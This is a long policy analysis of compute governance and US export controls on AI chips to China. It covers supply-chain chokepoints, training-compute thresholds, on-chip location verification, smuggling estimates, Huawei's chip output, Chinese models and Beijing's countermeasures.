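Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not including cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off a user, whereas a published algorithm is available to everyone. It is also quantifiable, since chips can be counted and their speeds are known.

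Supply is also unusually concentrated. ASML is the only maker of the EUV machines that TSMC uses to print processors. TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips of 10 nanometres and below in 2020. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes it as making almost all advanced processors. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, but TSMC makes those too.

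Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the concentration of the AI supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

Chips that have already left the factory are harder to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to specific companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million or so to smaller or unknown owners. It had identified the buildings housing just 15 percent of all the chips, though it had looked only for large facilities.

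Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The November 2026 rule on rented computing applies to clusters starting at about 758 H200s, which would draw only about one megawatt. BIS therefore cannot expect to find clusters that small by satellite, and depends on sales records, informants and the operators' own reports.

Developers are also learning to split a training run between sites, so several small clusters can do the work of a large one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore advise governments to track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret data centres. This advice is sound for chips that have not yet been made, provided few factories can make them.

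That condition may not last. Sastry and colleagues warn that a country without access to chips has a strong reason to build a separate supply chain, which would reduce everyone's ability to govern AI through compute. Barnett considers a radically new way of making chips unlikely in the near term, since past manufacturing methods took decades to mature. But China would not need a new method to build its own supply chain if it could reproduce the existing one.

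### A number can mark what matters

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted the same number in their laws on frontier models. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 H100s about 39 days at 30 percent of peak speed.

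Export officials were using such numbers decades earlier. CoCom had long defined restricted computers by their processing speed, and in 1991 its members adopted millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops) as the measure. Like today's TPP, it took account of bit length. The United States then treated any machine above 195 Mtops as a supercomputer, and raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996, civilian buyers in China could receive machines of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence, and by 2002 that limit was 190,000. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the limits. In 1999 Apple advertised the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, by saying that the US government classed it as a weapon.

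In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study that informed the 1996 change, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart proposed a test for such limits. A limit makes sense only if it falls between two levels of performance. The lower level is that of the most powerful computer a government can no longer control, because sellers have shipped too many or because the machines are small, cheap or easy to upgrade. The upper level is that of the least powerful computer that would serve a militarily important purpose. If the lower level passes the upper one, the government can no longer keep the capability from a determined buyer. The study put the lower level at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in 1995 and expected it to reach about 7,000 by 1997.

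AI makes this test harder to pass. The uncontrollable level rises as chips spread, as it did in the 1990s, while better algorithms lower the compute that a dangerous capability requires. Koopmanschap and Barten call their modern version of the test the enforcement breaking point. They ask how small a forbidden cluster can become before inspectors can no longer enforce the rule, and find that the search for hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail.

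Another weakness of a training threshold such as 10^26 operations is that developers do the counting themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent way to check the figures.

Hooker doubts that the number measures risk. She argues that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower figure, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Vague definitions of what counts also let developers keep the official total low. California's law closes part of this gap by counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts to each year's models and combine it with other measures of risk.

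A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10^26. Raising the threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable but exempts models that are no less dangerous than before. Ord adds that a threshold covering inference would have to depend on how people use a model, which no one can know when training ends.

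The best reply is to treat a compute threshold as only a first filter, which regulators should combine with tests of what a model can do, as Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Belfield explains that regulators need this filter because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, and by then a thief could already have copied the weights. Compute is one of the few things a regulator can know in advance. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that, whatever small models achieve, the most advanced models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

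Hooker's criticism is therefore a strong objection to using 10^26 as a definition of danger, but a much weaker one to using it to decide whom to question. Errors are more serious under export controls. A developer that crosses a reporting threshold by mistake has to fill in forms, but a buyer on the wrong side of an export threshold may get no chips.

### Rules can follow a chip after its sale

An export licence can set conditions on a chip's later use, but officials have trouble checking compliance from another continent. Engineers have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in the chip or its firmware that verify or enforce a rule.

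Location verification is the most practical of these. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. In a 10-millisecond round trip, a signal can cover at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor can pass a 10-millisecond test, but one on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, cannot.

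The weak point is the secret key. Scher and Thiergart explain that anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location, for instance by having another computer near the server answer in its place. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, and the regulator would learn only that it had stopped replying. The method also cannot identify the user, so a chip in Johor passes the test even if a company in Shanghai is renting it.

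By December 2025, Nvidia had built optional software for its customers that estimates a chip's location, partly from signal delay. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also require exporters to report signs of diversion or tampering to BIS.

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building "kill switches" and backdoors into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American calls for chip tracking. The security objection is strong against a switch that can disable a chip remotely, but weaker against a function that only answers a timing signal. Either feature could deter Chinese buyers, who have no easy way to confirm that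 the chip does nothing else.

Other proposals go much further. A chip might need a digital licence that expires unless the regulator renews it, or a meter that counts operations and stops the chip at a limit. The extra circuitry would be small. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, at most 400 million in all, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. It is harder to protect such circuits from tampering by a government that owns the chip and has a laboratory. Ansari says on-chip metering still requires research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Sastry and colleagues think remote shutdown may be worth its dangers only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

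These mechanisms could also support a treaty if both sides trusted them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of such hardware, recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could design the security processor together, or that each could supply its own, in which case the chip would lock itself if the two processors gave different results. That would require close technical cooperation between governments that now restrict each other's access to chips.

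### Denying compute to a rival makes AI safer

The case for denying rivals computing power rests on the delay this causes them. A developer two years ahead of its nearest rival can spend six months testing a worrying model and still be ahead, but a lead of only a few weeks would tempt it to skip the tests. Scher and Thiergart add that if strong export controls and good security preserved the American lead, the United States could govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least in the short term, without a treaty. Anthropic also wants the United States to tighten the controls and defend its advantage in compute through 2028.

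A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to proceed more cautiously. The export rules do not require this. They limit what foreign competitors can buy and leave American developers free to use the extra time to go faster. Those developers also race one another, and controls on China do not reduce that competition.

Critics believe that denying China advanced chips makes the race worse. The Chinese government can infer that the United States sees AI as a contest, which gives it a reason to hurry and to spend heavily on domestic chips. *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* adds that access to large amounts of compute no longer looks like a lasting advantage. If so, the controls damage relations to preserve a lead that will soon disappear. The damage matters because, as Barnett argues, a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint depends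 on rivals being able to verify each other's compliance.

The evidence for this is mixed. China was trying to build its own advanced chip industry well before 2022, so the controls did not create that ambition, though they surely made it more urgent. In November 2024, two years after the first chip rules, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, so some agreement on AI was still possible. But this one required little of either side and involved no inspections, which makes it weak evidence of whether China would let foreigners inspect its data centres while the embargo continues.

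Someone can accept all of Sastry and colleagues' arguments about compute and still oppose denying chips to particular countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using chip tracking, production quotas and export controls to halt the largest training runs everywhere, including in the United States. Belfield would use access to chips as an incentive. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country, in principle including China, could import the best chips if an international agency certified its safety rules.

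Belfield's plan needs the same chokepoints as the present controls but uses them differently. It works only while China wants foreign chips and believes it can earn them. China would have no reason to admit inspectors under an embargo without terms, and little reason if its own chip industry succeeded. Washington set terms when it reopened H200 sales in January 2026, but none concerned how safely the buyer develops its models.

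## Smuggling, and what the controls have achieved

People who argue over whether the chip controls work often mean different things by "work". They may mean that fewer advanced chips reach China, that China's own chipmaking has slowed, or that Chinese AI models have fallen further behind American ones. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The controls could keep Nvidia's chips out of China and so give Huawei the customers it needs to improve its own chips. A developer with few chips could still train a strong model by using them well.

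### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have entered China. Researchers start from the cases that reporters and investigators have found, then estimate how many went undetected.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training capacity that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. The researchers simulated small and large smuggling operations many times, taking their number and size from press reports where they could. They also found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, but considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

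Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025 and converts it into H100-equivalents, so that faster chips count for more. Epoch made two estimates. It based the first on the quantities in indictments and press investigations, discounted for false or exaggerated allegations and then scaled up to allow for undetected smuggling. It calculated the second by multiplying the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. Epoch's combined figure is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

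That result depends heavily on Epoch's guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached a similar total of 452,000, but the two estimates are not fully independent. The ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch also took its number of Chinese sellers for that year from CNAS.

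Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's list of allegations. The larger involves the American server maker Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and the company is not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but Epoch notes that the only amount they specify is $510 million worth.

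Some physical evidence supports the larger sum. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that the Thai company that reportedly received the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run them, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it did not say how many it had found there. According to Grunewald, Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them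 said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

Nvidia says the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Megaspeed also denies any violation and says that inspections by BIS, Malaysian officials and Nvidia found none. However, the US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed an ongoing criminal investigation in a joint statement on 16 November, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). They said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after that. If Nvidia is right that no chips are missing, Epoch's list of allegations shrinks by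 about two fifths.

Cases that have ended in convictions are much smaller. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty (*U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). They had "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That total includes failed attempts, and Epoch counts only 1,776 chips from the case as having reached China. Officials seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. The Wire China notes that the announcement came the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

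Prosecutors have since brought larger cases, including one in October 2026 involving servers worth more than $300 million (the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026)). Penalties have sometimes been light. In June, a California court sentenced a man to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026)). CNAS calculated that the probable profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than twice BIS's annual spending on enforcement.

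The highest recent claim comes from Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, who say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the power draw of an H100 cluster, that would be about 1.2 million H100s. Their public evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears only in the Chinese figures.

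The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the servers in the category must contain AI chips, because those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000. These prices are persuasive evidence of a large trade in AI servers, worth at least $11 billion in 2026 by their count. But the figure of 1.5 gigawatts cannot be derived from the customs data alone. It rests partly on private sources and on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

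Other evidence shows that some of the newest chips reach China, but not how many. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips was installed at a Chinese data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted chips to Chinese universities.

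The uncertainty about smuggling matters less for China's overall position than these ranges suggest. Epoch's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, out of about 22 million worldwide. Smuggled chips would bring its share to about 7 percent at the low end of Epoch's range and 13 percent at the high end. Before the controls, Chinese customers provided a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The controls have therefore probably reduced the number of advanced chips in China considerably, despite extensive smuggling. However, part of the fall in China's share comes from the huge increase in American spending.

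### China's own chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Shanghai foundry SMIC makes most of their processors. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1 to 2 percent of the United States' 6.89 million.

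Even these figures overstate what SMIC can make, because many Ascend chips contain processors made by TSMC. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million Ascend dies, the individual pieces of silicon, from TSMC through another company, despite US rules. The Ascend 910C joins two dies, so these were enough for about a million chips, or about 750,000 after packaging losses. At Kessler's rate, that supply would have lasted Huawei more than three years. Huawei has not published the share of its output that used TSMC dies, but most of the 910Cs made up to 2025 could have contained them.

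SMIC makes its best chips without EUV machines, so it needs more steps and ruins more dies. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that close to 40 percent of 910C chips worked, about double the share a year earlier. Factory space is less of a problem. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and its baseline forecast was that Ascend production would need at most 20,000.

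High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. Huawei stockpiled foreign HBM before the American restrictions of December 2024, and its main domestic supplier, CXMT, has only begun to make the more advanced kinds. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to produce about two million stacks in 2026. Each 910C chip needs eight, so that would be enough for only about 250,000.

The controls on memory and chipmaking machines have the clearest effect, because they restrict the stages of production where Huawei has the fewest alternatives. Some of these restrictions predate October 2022. The Dutch government, under American pressure, had since 2019 withheld permission to ship an EUV machine to China.

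China was trying to make its own chips long before the controls that critics say pushed it to do so. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 called for greater self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019. In July 2022, three months before the controls, the research firm TechInsights identified a chip that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process.

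The controls changed the market for Chinese chips. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's products, which were faster and had better software. By early 2025, according to CNAS, developers had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips. Once Nvidia's best products became hard to get, Huawei gained customers that state subsidies had not won for it. The controls therefore probably sped up Chinese self-reliance by increasing demand for domestic chips, but made it harder to achieve by restricting the supply of chipmaking machines and memory. So far the second effect appears stronger, since Huawei's output remains small and its chips weak. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast that Huawei's production capacity will fall from 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2 percent in 2027.

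### Chinese models

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, shows that the 2022 rule let through enough good hardware for a skilled company to train a strong model. DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 H800s, which were legal when Nvidia sold them, and it performed about as well as leading American models on many tests. V3 is the most cited evidence that the controls failed, but it does not show what DeepSeek could have done with the weaker chips that remained legal after October 2023.

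The figure of 2,048 chips also covers only the final training run. DeepSeek needed more computing power for the experiments that led to it, and needs more to serve users. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Epoch found in a separate analysis that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so the controls have not kept China years behind.

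The gap in computing power is wider. Lennart Heim estimated in 2025 that America had ten times as much as China, which roughly fits Epoch's figures for chips that China owns. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts their total, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could add more than 60 percent to the computing power China has from its own chips. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

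Some of the best Chinese models may depend on these chips. According to financing documents cited by Grunewald, Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Researchers have also found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). These signs alone do not prove smuggling, because a developer could have rented the same chips in Malaysia.

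Del Sozzo and colleagues measured only the gap between the best Nvidia chip available in the United States and the best one Nvidia could export. The B300 has a TPP of about 56,000, which is 23.6 times that of the H20. Once the US government allowed sales of the H200, the gap fell to 3.54 times, the same as under the 2022 rule. The B300's advantage per dollar fell from 5.16 times to 2.57. The calculation assumes that the controls hold and that no other company sells a comparable chip. It also ignores memory. Because it compares single chips, it doesn't measure how many chips China has or how good its models are.

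Nobody can observe how China's AI developers would have fared with unrestricted access to chips after 2022. They might have caught up with the Americans, or still trailed by the same few months because they lacked money or experience. Improvements in algorithms, distillation and rising American investment also affected the gap during those years. Anyone who attributes the whole lag to the controls, or concludes from DeepSeek that they did nothing, is guessing what would have happened without them.

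### Countermeasures and costs

China has answered with export controls of its own. It produces nearly all the world's raw gallium and most of its germanium, metals used in chips and optical equipment. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for both, and in December 2024, a day after the American restrictions on HBM, it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, it extended its controls to seven rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week that May because it could not get enough magnets.

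China went further in October 2025, announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This copied the American practice of claiming authority over foreign-made products. Days earlier, BIS had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. China also suspended its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States, but kept the April licensing system. Its mineral controls had won it relief from an American export rule, which the Soviet Union never achieved against CoCom.

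The suspension of the October measures was to last until 10 November 2026. A week after that date, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from the "important consensus" between the two presidents by restricting remote access to chips. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but announced none in that statement (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

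Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips that Washington allows. In August 2025, weeks after the US government agreed to license the H20 again, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid it, and Epoch AI notes that China then restricted imports. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. American controls cannot explain why China lacks chips that the United States was willing to license. Beijing may be protecting Huawei's market, or it may distrust American hardware. In either case, it seems to accept slower AI development now so that it can be less dependent later.

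American companies bear some of the cost. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls with suppliers whose customers had not. The affected firms lost Chinese customers without finding enough new ones elsewhere. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 percent relative to the market when the controls were announced, a combined loss of about $130 billion. Unlike estimates of China's progress, the study has a comparison group, but it doesn't measure the controls' effect on China.

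The November 2026 rule on rented computing affected the market before its licensing deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks paused loans for related data centres. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, though some of the delayed business may resume once operators get licences. The firm expects that Chinese developers may move their training to China and run the finished models abroad. That would increase demand for chips inside China, and therefore the profits from smuggling them.
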